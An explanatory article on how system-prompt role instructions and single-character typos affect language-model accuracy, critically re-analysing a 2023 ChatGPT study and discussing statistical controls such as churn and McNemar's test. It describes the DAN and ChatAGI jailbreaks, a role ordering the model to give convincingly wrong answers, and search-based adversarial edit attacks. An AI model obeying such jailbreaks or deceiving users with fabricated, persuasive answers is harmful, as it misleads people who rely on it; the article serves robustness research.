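# How role instructions in the system prompt and single-character edits affect the reliability of large language models

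## System prompts, reliability and how a model reads characters

A large language model is a program that continues a text one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on language models that these companies have trained further on text laid out as conversations, so that the continuation is a reply. The model's input usually also includes a system prompt, which is text that the chatbot's provider, or a developer who builds an application on the model, places before the conversation. The user usually does not see it. The system prompt often contains a role instruction, which tells the model who it is, for instance "You are a helpful assistant". Many papers call this instruction a persona.

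*In ChatGPT We Trust?* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured how often ChatGPT answers correctly when it is given a role instruction and when the question contains a single wrong character. Ideally, neither change would affect the answers, because neither has much to do with the facts in question. Telling a model that it is a helpful assistant adds no information about chemistry, and a person who reads "meltde" instead of "melted" still understands the question.

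### One request and who writes it

A request of the kind that Shen and colleagues sent to ChatGPT has only two messages. The system message reads "You are a helpful assistant". The user message contains a short passage on the ingredients of a Long Island Iced Tea (vodka, tequila, rum, triple sec, gin and a splash of cola), a question about whether the drink has tea in it, and an instruction on the form of the answer. The correct answer is no.

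Most requests from software also take this form. In *Prompts in the Wild* (2026), a study of prompts collected from program code, 64% of the prompts had exactly two messages, and 96% of those consisted of a system message followed by a user message. Another 27% had a single message, most often a user message with no system prompt. *Prompts in the Wild* infers that developers treat the system message as fixed configuration and the user message as the part that varies. If so, a poor role instruction affects every question sent through the application, whereas a typing error in a user message affects only that question.

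Several people can write parts of one request. In the iced tea example, the developer wrote the system message and the user typed the question, but the passage came from Wikipedia, whose editors have no part in the conversation. The provider may also add text. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, reserves the label "system" for messages from OpenAI and uses "developer" for messages from the application's maker. In 2023 the developer's text went into the system message, so "system" can mean different things in older and newer papers. Both kinds of message count as system prompts here. Users may not know that either exists, and developers may not know what OpenAI has added above their own text. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) calls the developer an "operator". Operators typically write in the system prompt, where they can set a persona,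 and an operator can also be the user.

Both companies rank these sources. OpenAI puts system messages above developer messages and developer messages above user messages, while quoted text and the output of software tools have no authority unless a higher instruction grants it. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study of what users think of system prompts, gives an example in which a system prompt forbids copyrighted content, a user asks for a picture of Mario and Luigi, and the model refuses. Anthropic describes a similar order but says it is not strict, since users have some entitlements that operators cannot remove. The two documents agree on pasted text. If someone had slipped the words "answer yes" into the passage about the cocktail, the model should treat them as part of the passage and not as an order.

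Nothing in the input enforces this ranking. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company that hosts many openly available models, explains that software joins the messages into one continuous text and inserts special markers to show where each message begins and whose it is. The result "is still just a sequence of tokens", which are units of text such as words or parts of words. The markers are a convention that each model learned in training. Two chat models that started from the same base model use different markers, and either would perform far worse with the other's. Some models have no place for a system message. For these, *PORTS* (2026), a method for helping language models pick software tools, puts the system message's text at the start of the user message.

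A role instruction is therefore ordinary input text that the model has been trained to give weight to. Whatever the model can recall about medicine comes from its training, and the instruction "You are a doctor" only adds a few words to the text that the model continues. Those words may still affect which continuation the model produces. In an example from Hugging Face's guide, a model plays a friendly chatbot that talks like a pirate, and a user asks it how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The model answers in pirate dialect that a human can eat none. The instruction changed the style of the answer but not the fact, though one example cannot show how often that happens.

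Training also imperfectly teaches models how much weight to give instructions. OpenAI writes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its models do not yet fully behave as the Model Spec describes. Training can lag behind changes to the Spec and cannot cover every situation. A model can also give the right outputs in training for the wrong reasons, then act differently in new situations.

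### Two measures of reliability

Shen and colleagues measure reliability by the correctness of a model's answers and by whether it recognizes unanswerable questions. For yes/no and multiple-choice questions, correctness is the share that the model gets right. For free-text answers, it is a score for how much the wording overlaps with that of a reference answer.

The second measure is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model declines to answer or points out that no answer exists. A question is unanswerable if nobody knows the answer, or if the model is supposed to answer from a passage that does not contain the answer. One example in the ChatGPT study is who composed the tune of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", where a reliable response would acknowledge that nobody knows.

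A model's correctness can improve while its ability to recognise unanswerable questions gets worse. In an invented example, a test has 100 questions, of which 80 have answers and 20 do not. With no role instruction, the model gets 60 of the 80 right, gets 10 wrong and needlessly declines the other 10. It recognises 12 of the 20 unanswerable questions. The developer then adds "You are an expert who always has an answer". The model now attempts the 10 questions it had declined and gets 6 of them right, which raises correctness from 75% to 82.5%. But it recognises only 4 of the 20 unanswerable questions, a fall from 60% to 20%. The instruction looks like an improvement if only correctness is measured, but users now get invented answers to 16 of the 20 unanswerable questions, up from 8.

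A model can just as easily fail in the opposite way. If it declines every question, it scores perfectly on the second measure and zero on the first, so neither score means much without the other. The right balance depends on how the model is used. Shen and colleagues argue that recognition matters most in fields like law and medicine, where the person asking often cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one. Providers treat a related problem as a design question. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company revised the *Model Spec* in August 2026 partly to clarify how a model should handle a question that rests on a false or unsupported premise.

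### From characters to tokens

A language model receives the word "young" as a number rather than as the five letters a person reads. Following the text from the keyboard to the model helps explain why one wrong letter can matter so much.

Before training begins, a model's makers first fix its vocabulary, the list of all the pieces of text it can take in. A common method starts with single characters, finds the two neighbours that occur together most often in a large body of text, adds the pair to the list as a new piece, and repeats this many thousands of times. Frequent words end up as single pieces, while rarer words are split into several. Vocabularies vary a good deal in size. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives about 33,000 pieces for Mistral-7B and about 256,000 for Gemma-2-9B.

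A program called a tokenizer cuts each question into pieces from a fixed list and replaces each piece with its position in that list. For each position, the model has a long row of numbers, called an embedding, that it learned in training. All later computation uses these embeddings in place of the pieces. An embedding contains information about how its piece is spelled only if the model happened to learn the spelling from its training data.

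This is the usual explanation for the well-known failure of large models to count the Rs in "strawberry". *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026), which proposes a way to build spelling into the embeddings, notes that many models have since improved on that question but that recent ones still make mistakes on small variants of it. Even a correctly spelled word may not be split at natural boundaries. In an example from *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025), a tokenizer splits "Ostriches" into the four tokens "O", "str", "ich" and "es".

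A typo can change how a word is split into tokens. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) uses the example of "young", which is a single token for the tokenizer in question. Inserting one letter gives "youneg", which is not in the vocabulary, so the tokenizer splits it into "you" and "neg", which are. Instead of the row of numbers for "young", the model receives one row for a pronoun and another for a fragment that also begins "negative". If the next word is "swan", as it is in the paper, the context may be enough for the model to recover the meaning, but this requires extra processing that the correct spelling would not.

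How much a wrong character changes the way a word is split depends on the tokenizer. According to *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenizers, a single wrong character tends to do more harm when the tokenizer keeps whole words as single tokens, because a familiar word is then split into unfamiliar pieces. A tokenizer that works with smaller units splits the word in much the same way with or without the error.

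Some typos produce valid text with a different meaning. Typing "from" for "form" gives another common word, which a tokenizer will probably keep whole, so the model receives familiar input. Numbers are the worst case because, as Zhu and colleagues point out, an altered numeral is still a valid number. If "15 apples" becomes "16 apples", the 16 is too short to split and has no dictionary entry to check it against. Unlike the misspelling "youneg", it shows no sign of being an error, and no spell-checker could restore the 15.

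Altered numerals can also distort scoring. If an edit changes 15 to 16, a model that calculates correctly with 16 is marked wrong because the answer key is still based on 15. A person would be marked wrong for the same reason. Some of the measured loss on arithmetic tests with altered numerals therefore doesn't reflect a weakness of the model.

### Random edits, searched edits and where they fall

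A character edit inserts, deletes or replaces a character, or swaps two. In a random edit, the position is chosen by chance. Zhu and colleagues simulate typos by altering one randomly chosen character in a fixed share of a prompt's words, from 5% to 30%. One version replaces a letter with one from a neighbouring key ("expkains" for "explains"), and another swaps two adjacent letters ("meltde" for "melted"). Even at a 10% rate, a sixty-word problem contains six damaged words, so a large fall in accuracy reported in a paper may reflect many typos rather than one.

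A searched edit is one that somebody chose from many candidates because it makes the model fail. Shen and colleagues assume an attacker who can send questions to ChatGPT and read the replies but has no access to its internals. The attacker starts with a question the model answers correctly and tries altered versions of it, no more than ten in most of their attacks. Some versions swap letters, some use misspellings that people really make, and some use lookalike characters such as "â" for "a". The search succeeds when the model answers one of these versions incorrectly.

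The same misspelling can count as random in one experiment and as searched in another, depending on how it was selected. Selection has a large effect on the results. If any one edit has a 5% chance of turning a right answer into a wrong one, an attacker with ten independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. (Some of those successes may not be caused by the edit, because a model's answers can vary by chance.) In this example, the risk from an ordinary user's careless typo is still 5%, so the 40% should be quoted only as the success rate of someone trying to make the model wrong.

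The location of an edit also matters. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) uses typos as a comparison for other changes to the input. In its tests of knowledge and arithmetic, it puts typos only in the text of the problem and leaves the system prompt and the answer-format markers unchanged. This keeps the task intact, but it also means that the results don't cover misspelled system prompts. A typo in the system prompt differs from one in a question because only the developer or the provider can cause it, it recurs with every question, and one careful proofreading removes it.

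Most of the experiments on roles and edits take their questions from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Three benchmarks recur. MMLU has multiple-choice questions that test knowledge across 57 subjects, including law and medicine. GSM8K has school arithmetic word problems that take several steps and have numerical answers. BoolQ pairs yes/no questions that people typed into Google with passages from Wikipedia, and it includes the iced tea question. Blind guessing scores about 25% on MMLU, where each question has four options, about 50% on BoolQ and close to 0% on GSM8K, so accuracy can fall much further on GSM8K than on BoolQ.

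## The 2023 study that measured both effects in ChatGPT

Shen and colleagues released their study in April 2023, five months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. They ran each experiment twice for the first version and reported five runs in a later revision. The revised figures are therefore better to use, and some of them changed the findings.

Shen and colleagues tested gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, a fixed version of ChatGPT's model from 1 March 2023. OpenAI shut this version down on 13 September 2024, according to its *Deprecations* page, so outsiders can no longer repeat the experiments on it. They left the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token, at its default of 1. At this setting, the model picks each token at random, weighted by probability, instead of always taking the most probable one as it does at 0. The same input can therefore get a right answer on one run and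 a wrong one on the next.

### The questions and how the study scored them

The questions came from ten benchmarks. BoolQ has yes/no questions. Four benchmarks have multiple-choice questions: OpenbookQA and ARC test school science, CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge, and RACE consists of English reading exams for students in China. For SQuAD1 and SQuAD2, the model must copy its answer from a Wikipedia passage. For TruthfulQA, ELI5 and NarrativeQA, it must answer in its own words.

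Shen and colleagues drew about 10,400 questions from these sets, used software to sort them by topic, and dropped those the software could not classify with reasonable confidence. That left 5,695 questions in eight fields, including law, medicine and history. The filter allowed comparisons between fields, but it removed almost half of the sample and kept only questions with an obvious topic.

Of the 5,695 questions, 410 have no answer. Of these, 356 came from SQuAD2, where people wrote them to look like questions the passage does answer, and 54 came from TruthfulQA. With no role instruction, the model recognised 26.6% of the unanswerable questions. In the revision's additional test on 1,000 questions, GPT-4, then the newest model, recognised only 14.3%, although it answered slightly more of the other questions correctly. A random sample of that size would contain only about 70 unanswerable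 questions, so the GPT-4 figure is rough. All the tests of roles and edits used the older model.

The scores for answers in the model's own words are much harder to trust than the multiple-choice results, because they measure shared wording with a reference answer. On ELI5, which collects explanations written for a five-year-old, the model scored 19.6 with no role and 20.4 when told to give wrong answers. Either the model ignored that instruction on these questions, or the score does not distinguish true explanations from false ones.

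### Eight roles

Shen and colleagues compared an empty system message with eight roles: four they called benign, two "bad" and two jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a text meant to make a model ignore its safety rules. The two they tested, DAN and ChatAGI, were circulating on Reddit at the time. The table gives the revised paper's average scores on four of the ten benchmarks. The first three columns are percentages of correct answers, and the SQuAD2 column is a word-overlap score out of 100.

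| Role | What the system message told the model | OpenbookQA | CommonsenseQA | RACE | SQuAD2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 79.4 | 76.6 | 84.6 | 44.1 |
| Assistant | It is a helpful assistant | 81.0 | 77.5 | 85.4 | 41.9 |
| Expert | It is a doctor, lawyer, science teacher or the like, to match the question's field | 83.3 | 78.1 | 85.0 | 41.8 |
| Expert-CoT | It is such a professional and should think step by step | 83.2 | 77.6 | 85.3 | 42.4 |
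| Expert-R | It is such an expert and should return "None", with a reason, if it can't answer | 80.9 | 75.4 | 84.5 | 49.9 |
| Bad | It is a bad assistant | 80.6 | 76.6 | 85.3 | 42.2 |
| Bad-M | It is a bad assistant and should give wrong answers convincingly | 57.7 | 37.1 | 83.5 | 36.5 |
| DAN | It is a character free of the usual limits, who never admits to being unable to do something | 77.8 | 72.1 | 65.1 | 34.7 |
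| ChatAGI | It is an unrestricted AI with boundless knowledge | 81.3 | 75.4 | 84.1 | 39.4 |

The most informative comparisons in the study are between system messages that differ by only a word or a sentence. The Assistant and Bad messages are identical except that one has "helpful" where the other has "bad", and their scores differ by less than one point on each of the ten benchmarks. Shen and colleagues were surprised that the Bad role did so little harm, and suggested that the model might be robust to simple negative words. Both roles beat the empty system message on the same eight benchmarks, so the word "helpful" probably did not produce the Assistant role's gains.

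The Bad-M message is the Bad message plus an order to answer wrongly and convince the user. That one added sentence lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 76.6% to 37.1%. Expert-R is the Expert message plus a sentence that permits the model to return "None". This raised the SQuAD2 score by 8.1 points but lowered accuracy by 2.4 points on OpenbookQA and 2.7 on CommonsenseQA, two datasets in which every question has an answer.

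Changing only the identity in the system prompt affected ChatGPT's scores much less than changing the instructions about what to do. Replacing "You are a helpful assistant" with "You are a science teacher", or whichever profession fit the question, moved the score by more than a point on only one of the ten benchmarks, OpenbookQA. The expert identity scored 2.2 points higher there, a difference of five to six questions out of the 250 the study used.

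The DAN role fits that pattern less well. It cut accuracy on the RACE reading exams from 84.6% to 65.1%, while ChatAGI, a jailbreak with much the same purpose, left it at 84.1%. Shen and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks push the model into answering questions that have no answer. That may well explain the low SQuAD2 scores, but every RACE question has an answer, so the largest fall from a jailbreak remains unexplained. It is also the best support for their advice to test a role before putting it into an application, since the difference between the two jailbreaks would be hard to predict from reading them.

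The model did not fully obey even Bad-M. On CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, a model that always followed the order would have scored close to zero. On RACE, the order lowered the score by about one point. In *How to format inputs to ChatGPT models*, a guide for developers, OpenAI says that this version of the model generally pays less attention to the system message and recommends putting important instructions elsewhere. *The role of system prompts*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes documentation in which the company promised to train future models "to pay stronger attention to system messages". The role instructions in this study may therefore have had less influence than they would have on a later model.

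### An unstable baseline

Most of the paper's claims about roles compare a role with the empty system message, but scores with the empty message varied far more between runs than they should have. On SQuAD2, the revised paper reports 44.1 ± 4.2 with no role. With a role, the ± figure was below 1 in every case but one. If these are standard deviations across the five runs, as seems likely, randomness in the model's answers cannot plausibly explain the 4.2. Even if each of the 698 SQuAD2 questions scored 0 or 100 at random, at equal odds, the average would have a standard deviation of only about 1.9 points between runs. The SQuAD1 score with no role, 69.0 ± 4.1, has the same problem. Something else probably differed between the runs with no role, such as how the model formatted its answers.

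The change from the first version to the revision points the same way.

| Result | April 2023, two runs | Revised, five runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenbookQA, no role → Expert | 78.0 → 83.0 | 79.4 → 83.3 |
| CommonsenseQA, no role → Bad-M | 75.9 → 35.3 | 76.6 → 37.1 |
| SQuAD2, no role → most benign roles | 48.0 → about 41 | 44.1 → about 42 |
| Unanswerable questions recognised, no role → lowest reported | 27.8% → 8.7% | 26.6% → 9.1% |
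| Answerable questions refused, no role → fewest | 48 → 11 | 28.6 → 12.2 |

The OpenbookQA and CommonsenseQA results held up. On SQuAD2, the apparent harm from benign roles shrank from about seven points to about two, mostly because the score with no role fell. Two points is well within the ± 4.2 that the paper reports for the empty message, so the evidence that benign roles damage performance on SQuAD2 is weak. The number of refused questions with no role also dropped, from 48 to 28.6, while the lowest number with a role hardly changed.

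Another reason to interpret SQuAD2 scores with care is that a high score can come from good reading or from a readiness to decline questions. Under the benchmark's usual scoring, declining an unanswerable question earns full marks. Just over half of the SQuAD2 questions in the study have no answer, so a program that declined every question would score about 51, higher than the model did under any role.

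The revision also reversed one finding about unanswerable questions. In the April version, every role made the model worse at recognising them. In the revision, Expert-R raised the share it recognised from 26.6% to 29.4%, or about 11 more questions out of 410. The model still tried to answer about 70% of the unanswerable questions, even though it had been told explicitly that it could return "None". With the DAN role it recognised 9.1%, which is roughly as expected because the DAN prompt forbids the model to admit inability.

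ChatGPT refused fewer answerable questions under every role except Expert-R than it did with no role. It refused the fewest under Expert-CoT, 12.2, compared with 13.4 under ChatAGI and 15 under DAN. Shen and colleagues found it odd that a plain request to think step by step reduced refusals more than jailbreaks written to prevent them. Even with no role, ChatGPT refused only 28.6 of the 5,285 answerable questions, about half a percent, so fewer refusals can explain very little of any gain in correctness.

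Roles also affected the wording of wrong answers. One test question was which states are more obese than West Virginia, and the reference answer is that none are. With no role, the model named several states and cited "recent studies". As an expert told to think step by step, it attributed its list to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and in the same sentence stated that West Virginia had the highest rate in the country. As a bad assistant, it gave invented percentages to one decimal place. Shen and colleagues read the answers to 100 questions and judged that roles tended to make false answers more convincing, but this is an impression, since they do not report a count.

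*Xinyue Shen*, a bibliography of the first author's work through 2025, lists the study's 2023 preprint but no later conference or journal version that might have settled these discrepancies.

### Attacks on 65 questions

In the second half of the study, Shen and colleagues picked 65 yes/no and multiple-choice questions that the model had answered correctly and ran six existing attack methods on them. Three methods edit characters, two replace words, and one rewrites the whole sentence. Five of the six used only the model's answers and could make at most ten queries per question.

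The exception, TextFooler, requires the model's confidence score for each option. It uses these scores to find the words that matter most to the answer, then replaces them with similar words until the answer changes. ChatGPT did not provide confidence scores, so Shen and colleagues wrote a prompt that told it to return only a score for each option, and checked that the correct option tended to receive the highest score. TextFooler needed between 33 and 92 queries per question on average, depending on the benchmark.

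The table gives each method's attack success rate, the share of the questions that the model got wrong after the attack. The number of questions in each column is inferred from the published figures.

| Attack | What it changes | BoolQ (10) | CommonsenseQA (20) | OpenbookQA (11) | ARC (7) | RACE (17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER | Letters, to lookalikes such as "â" | 100% | 45% | 73% | 29% | 6% |
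| Swap | The order of letters within words | 100% | 30% | 55% | 14% | 12% |
| Nat | Words, to misspellings that people really make | 100% | 63% | 64% | 29% | 12% |
| Synonyms | Words, to synonyms from fixed rules | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| TextFooler | The most important words, to similar ones | 100% | 41% | 40% | 0% | 11% |
| SCPN | The whole sentence, to a paraphrase | 100% | 65% | 64% | 86% | 29% |

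The paper does not break the 65 questions down by benchmark, but the reported fractions strongly suggest the split. The ARC results fit 7 questions, since the success rates of 0.14, 0.29 and 0.86 are one, two and six sevenths, and the average number of queries for Swap, 9.14, is 64 divided by 7. Similarly, the RACE results fit 17 questions, OpenbookQA 11, CommonsenseQA 20 and BoolQ 10. These add up to exactly 65, which is good evidence for this split. A few entries don't fit. Nat on CommonsenseQA matches 12 out of 19, and a rate of 2% for Synonyms would take at least 40 questions, so the methods did not all run on exactly the same set.

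With so few questions, many of the differences in the table are tiny. On ARC, a single question makes VIPER look twice as effective as Swap. The fractions also suggest that each attack ran only once. Shen and colleagues write that they repeated all experiments five times, but five runs on seven questions would give averages in thirty-fifths, and the ARC figures are all in sevenths.

In the BoolQ column, every method except Synonyms succeeded on all ten questions, and the three character methods and SCPN did so with the first altered version. A model that guessed when it met a garbled yes/no question would be right about half the time, so guessing can't explain those four methods' 40 failures in 40 attempts. Perhaps damaged questions pushed the model consistently towards one answer, or perhaps the scoring counted replies in an unexpected format as wrong. Shen and colleagues note that yes/no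 questions needed fewer queries but don't explain why. Without BoolQ, the inferred counts give success rates of 36% for VIPER, 27% for Swap and 43% for Nat.

The query counts suggest that those rates did not depend on allowing ten tries. On CommonsenseQA, VIPER averaged 5.95 queries per question over 20 questions, or 119 in total. If the 11 failed searches each tried ten different alterations, they account for 110 queries. That leaves nine queries for nine successes, so every success would have come on the first attempt. The figures for Nat on the same benchmark work out the same way. If so, a provider could not reliably catch such attacks by watching for repeated queries, a defence that Shen and colleagues propose.

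First attempts could succeed so often because the edits were much heavier than ordinary typing errors. The character methods changed between 4 and 20 characters per question on average, with a swap of two letters usually counted as two changes. In the paper's example, Swap turned "Birds carrying away fruit helps the tree" into "Brids caryring aawy furit hleps the tere", which damages six of the seven words.

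The amount of damage also undermines Shen and colleagues' conclusion that ChatGPT copes well with artificial errors and less well with natural misspellings and lookalikes. They based this on Nat and VIPER usually succeeding more often than Swap, but both methods changed more characters than Swap on every benchmark. The model may simply have done worse when more of the question was damaged.

Paraphrasing was the most successful method overall, but some of its successes may not count because an attack is supposed to preserve the meaning of the question. For example, SCPN shortened the sentence about the birds to "bird helps the tree", which omits the fruit and therefore the reason for the correct answer. The options were that the tree would grow, fertilize, reproduce or conquer. The model chose "fertilize", which the study counted as an error, but a person given the shortened question could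 not have known that "reproduce" was correct either.

### The single-character example

The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim than any of these rates: "even a single character change can negatively affect its reliability in certain cases". The evidence is two altered versions of the question about the birds, which differ by one letter. The Synonyms method replaced "helps" with "assists", and the model still correctly answered "reproduce". TextFooler replaced "helps" with "assist", and the model answered "conquer".

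However, both attacks replaced a word of the original question, and the one-letter difference is only between their outputs. The supposed edit therefore started from a paraphrase, and the failing version came from a method that searches for failures. None of the three character methods produced an example of this kind in the paper.

Removing the "s" from "assists" also changes the grammar. The subject of "birds carrying away fruit assists the tree" is the carrying away of fruit, but without the "s" the subject is the birds. Both sentences are correct, so the edit is not a typo in the usual sense. The model still made a mistake, because the right answer is the same for both.

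The model explained its answer "conquer" by saying that birds spread the tree's seeds, which helps it to colonise new habitats and conquer new territory. The biology was correct, but the word was an odd choice. For the Swap version, the model chose "grow" and ended its explanation by restating the question with the spelling corrected. Shen and colleagues describe both errors as confusion between a single tree and its species. The model understood the words in both cases, which makes it harder to be sure that the altered characters caused the errors. At a temperature of 1, the model might have answered "conquer" to the version with "assists" on another run, or "reproduce" to the version with "assist". The paper does not report repeated answers to either sentence.

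### What the design left out

The same uncertainty applies to all the attack results, because the study had no control in which the model received the unedited question again. Shen and colleagues assumed that the model could reliably answer the 65 questions because it had answered them correctly before. But a model whose answers are partly random will get some questions right by luck. It would eventually get those wrong if asked again without any edit, and an attack with ten tries gives it ten chances to do so. A fair control would have sent each original question as many times as the attack sent altered ones, and counted how often the answer changed. The published success rates therefore include an unknown number of errors that the edits did not cause.

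The Synonyms method also altered the questions, but the model almost never changed its answer, so luck alone probably doesn't explain rates of 30% to 70%. However, Synonyms averaged only one query per question, while the character methods averaged four to ten outside BoolQ, so it is a poor substitute for the missing control.

Shen and colleagues also did not test how roles and edits interact. They used unedited questions in the role experiments and ran all the attacks under one role, Expert-CoT, which they chose because they judged it the most reliable. They did not attack the model when it had an empty system message or acted as a plain assistant, so their results cannot show whether a role makes a model more or less sensitive to a misspelled question.

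## How to tell a real effect from chance

A wrong answer after an edit doesn't prove that the edit caused it. A model's answers vary when its software picks tokens at random, and they can also vary after an irrelevant change, such as a new date in the system prompt. An experiment on the effect of a role or a typo therefore has to measure how often answers change without it.

### Repeated tries

An attacker with ten tries can appear to succeed even if the edits have no effect. If a model answers an unedited question correctly 95% of the time, the chance of at least one wrong answer in ten tries is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The ChatGPT study did not control for this in its attacks on 65 questions.

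Random variation in a model's answers can look like the effect of an attack, even if the test includes only questions the model has already answered correctly. For example, a model might always get 60 of 100 questions right and get each of the other 40 right half the time. After one round, the 60 remain, along with about 20 of the 40. If someone asks these 80 questions ten more times without changing a character, nearly all of the 20 will get at least one wrong answer, so an attack that changes nothing would have a success rate of about 25%.

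In *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning*, Hou, Xiao and colleagues (2025) ran the missing kind of control. In their attack, a helper model rewrites a maths problem up to 15 times, until the target model gets it wrong. The attack rewrites whole questions rather than single characters, but the statistics are the same. They started from 300 GSM8K problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B, a small reasoning model, had already solved. The model failed on 61.7% of them under attack, and on 39.3% when asked the original problems just as many times. For a weaker Llama model, the figures were 94% and 68%.

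The rewriting had an effect, but repeating the unedited questions produced much of the headline rate without it. This comparison somewhat understates the attack's effect, because the repeated questions ran at a temperature of 0.6, while the attack figures come from the main experiment, which ran at 0. Unedited questions would have failed far less often at that temperature.

Hou and colleagues also sent each successful rewrite to the models five more times. The models answered correctly 41% to 54% of the time, depending on the model and the benchmark. Hou and colleagues take this as evidence of reproducible weaknesses, and the rewrites were clearly hard for these models. But the paper does not report the same retest on the original problems, which we would need to know how much harder the rewrites were.

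### Changes that should not matter

Many experiments avoid deliberate randomness by setting the temperature to 0, which is called greedy decoding. This should give the same answer to the same input every time, but it often doesn't. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran an identical test of Llama-3.1-8B twice on 25,282 questions, and 1.3% switched between right and wrong. When they moved the model to different hardware or software, which in theory leaves its calculations unchanged, 2.4% to 2.8% switched.

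Rounding can change a model's answer even when the prompt stays the same. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. If two tokens are almost equally probable, that difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different token.

An edit to the prompt can change a model's answer when the choice is close, whatever the edit says, and this can be mistaken for bias. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. When they instead paraphrased one sentence of each question, the model changed its answer on 14.1%, or about seven fewer questions.

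Yang and colleagues then re-examined an earlier study that had reported that models respond to patients' gender and to the writing style of a medical case. They compared each change with a paraphrase that altered about as many tokens. Only 5 of 120 tests remained statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about six at the usual 5% threshold. The same method found a clear gender bias in how models guess people's occupations from short biographies, so the control doesn't erase every effect.

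A role instruction such as "You are a doctor" should be compared with another sentence of similar length as well as with an empty system prompt. For typos, the matching control would be a correctly spelled rewording. If the typo and the rewording change equally many answers, the misspelling itself isn't the problem, and a spell-checker would not help.

### Net change and churn

Two versions of a prompt can have the same accuracy while getting different questions right. If each gets 50 out of 100, those may be the same 50 questions or, in the extreme case, entirely different ones. Churn is the share of questions that switch between correct and incorrect when the prompt changes. The change in accuracy is only the net result of these switches.

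Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, argued for measuring sensitivity question by question for this reason. For questions with a right answer, their score is churn averaged over all pairs of prompts. If a model answers a question correctly with 3 of 12 prompts, 27 of the 66 pairs disagree, so the question scores 0.41. They regard a model as highly robust if its average score across questions is below 0.1.

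McNemar's test, published in 1947, uses the switched questions to judge whether a change in accuracy is real. Questions that come out the same under both versions are no help in deciding which version is better, so the test ignores them. If the change has no real effect, each switched question is as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss. The difference between gains and losses then varies around zero, with a standard deviation equal to the square root of the number of switches. This gives

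z = (gained − lost) / √(gained + lost)

By luck alone, z falls beyond about 2 in either direction roughly 5% of the time. (With only a few switches, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly.)

Suppose a new role instruction raises accuracy from 84.09% to 86.86% on 487 questions, a net gain of about 13.5 questions. Many papers leave out a number that readers need to judge whether such a gain is convincing.

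| Questions that switched | Gained | Lost | z | Probability of a result this large by luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | about 19 | about 6 | 2.7 | 0.7% |
| 73 | about 43 | about 30 | 1.6 | 11% |

The role probably helped if there were 25 switches, but with 73 the same rise could easily be luck. Someone with only the two percentages might treat them as results from two separate sets of questions. That would give a z of about 1.2 in both cases and miss the likely improvement in the case with 25 switches. Kübler and colleagues estimate that, for typical tests of compressed models, this mistake makes the uncertainty look about 2.2 times as large as it is.

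Their results show why churn alone isn't enough either. They tested two ways of making Llama-3.1-8B cheaper to run by storing numbers less precisely. One switched the results on 8.7% of the questions and left accuracy unchanged. The other switched 9.0% and lowered accuracy by 0.79 points, or about 200 more losses than gains, which is far too many to be due to chance.

### Changing only the date

Many open models come with a chat template that inserts today's date into the system prompt. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, measured the effect of changing only this date. They tested six models with 3 to 24 billion parameters: two Llama models from Meta, SmolLM3 from Hugging Face, Granite from IBM, Mistral Small, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B. The questions came from GSM8K, four subjects of MMLU, HumanEval (short programming tasks), and IFEval (which tests whether a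 response follows instructions such as "use no commas").

Each of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark had 96 test questions. Zahran and colleagues used greedy decoding and kept the hardware, software and batch size (how many questions the computer handles at once) fixed. Repeating a run with the same date then reproduced every answer character for character, so any difference between the answers for two dates must come from the change of date.

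| What changed | Questions that switched (median of 24 combinations) |
|---|---|
| The date, by one day | 4.3% |
| The batch size, from 32 to 8 | 4.2% |
| The date, between two dates in 2024–2026 | 6.6% |

Accuracy hardly reflects these switches. Between two dates in 2024–2026, it moved by a median of only 2.3 points, which is close to what chance would produce. Switching 6.6% of 96 questions means about six switches, and if each is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, they move the score by about two points on average. The pattern also holds when many more answers switch. SmolLM3 switched between right and wrong on 20.5% of its programming tasks between dates, but its score moved by 3.5 points, close to the 3.7 expected by chance.

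In one MMLU question, the model must find the zeros of x² + 1 in a number system that contains only 0 and 1, where 1 + 1 equals 0. The answer doesn't depend on the date, but Llama-3.2-3B chose the right option when the system prompt contained 12 February 2025 and the wrong one when it contained 10 February. In the 10 February response, it calculated that 1² + 1 = 2 and treated 2 as nonzero.

Changing the batch size, which contains no information, switched about as many answers as changing the date by one day, so the results do not show that models are especially sensitive to dates. For four of the six models, moving the date by a day also switched about as many answers as moving it by months or years, which suggests that any small disturbance would have a similar effect. For the two Llama models, however, a one-day change switched about half as many answers as a larger one, and their output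 depended largely on the month.

A model with a churn of 6.6% would count as highly robust by Zhuo and colleagues' threshold. That much churn still matters for research on roles and typos, because effects of two or three points on a hundred questions are no larger than those a change of date produces. With the same churn, the typical random difference between two versions falls from about 2.6 points on 96 questions to 0.8 on 1,000.

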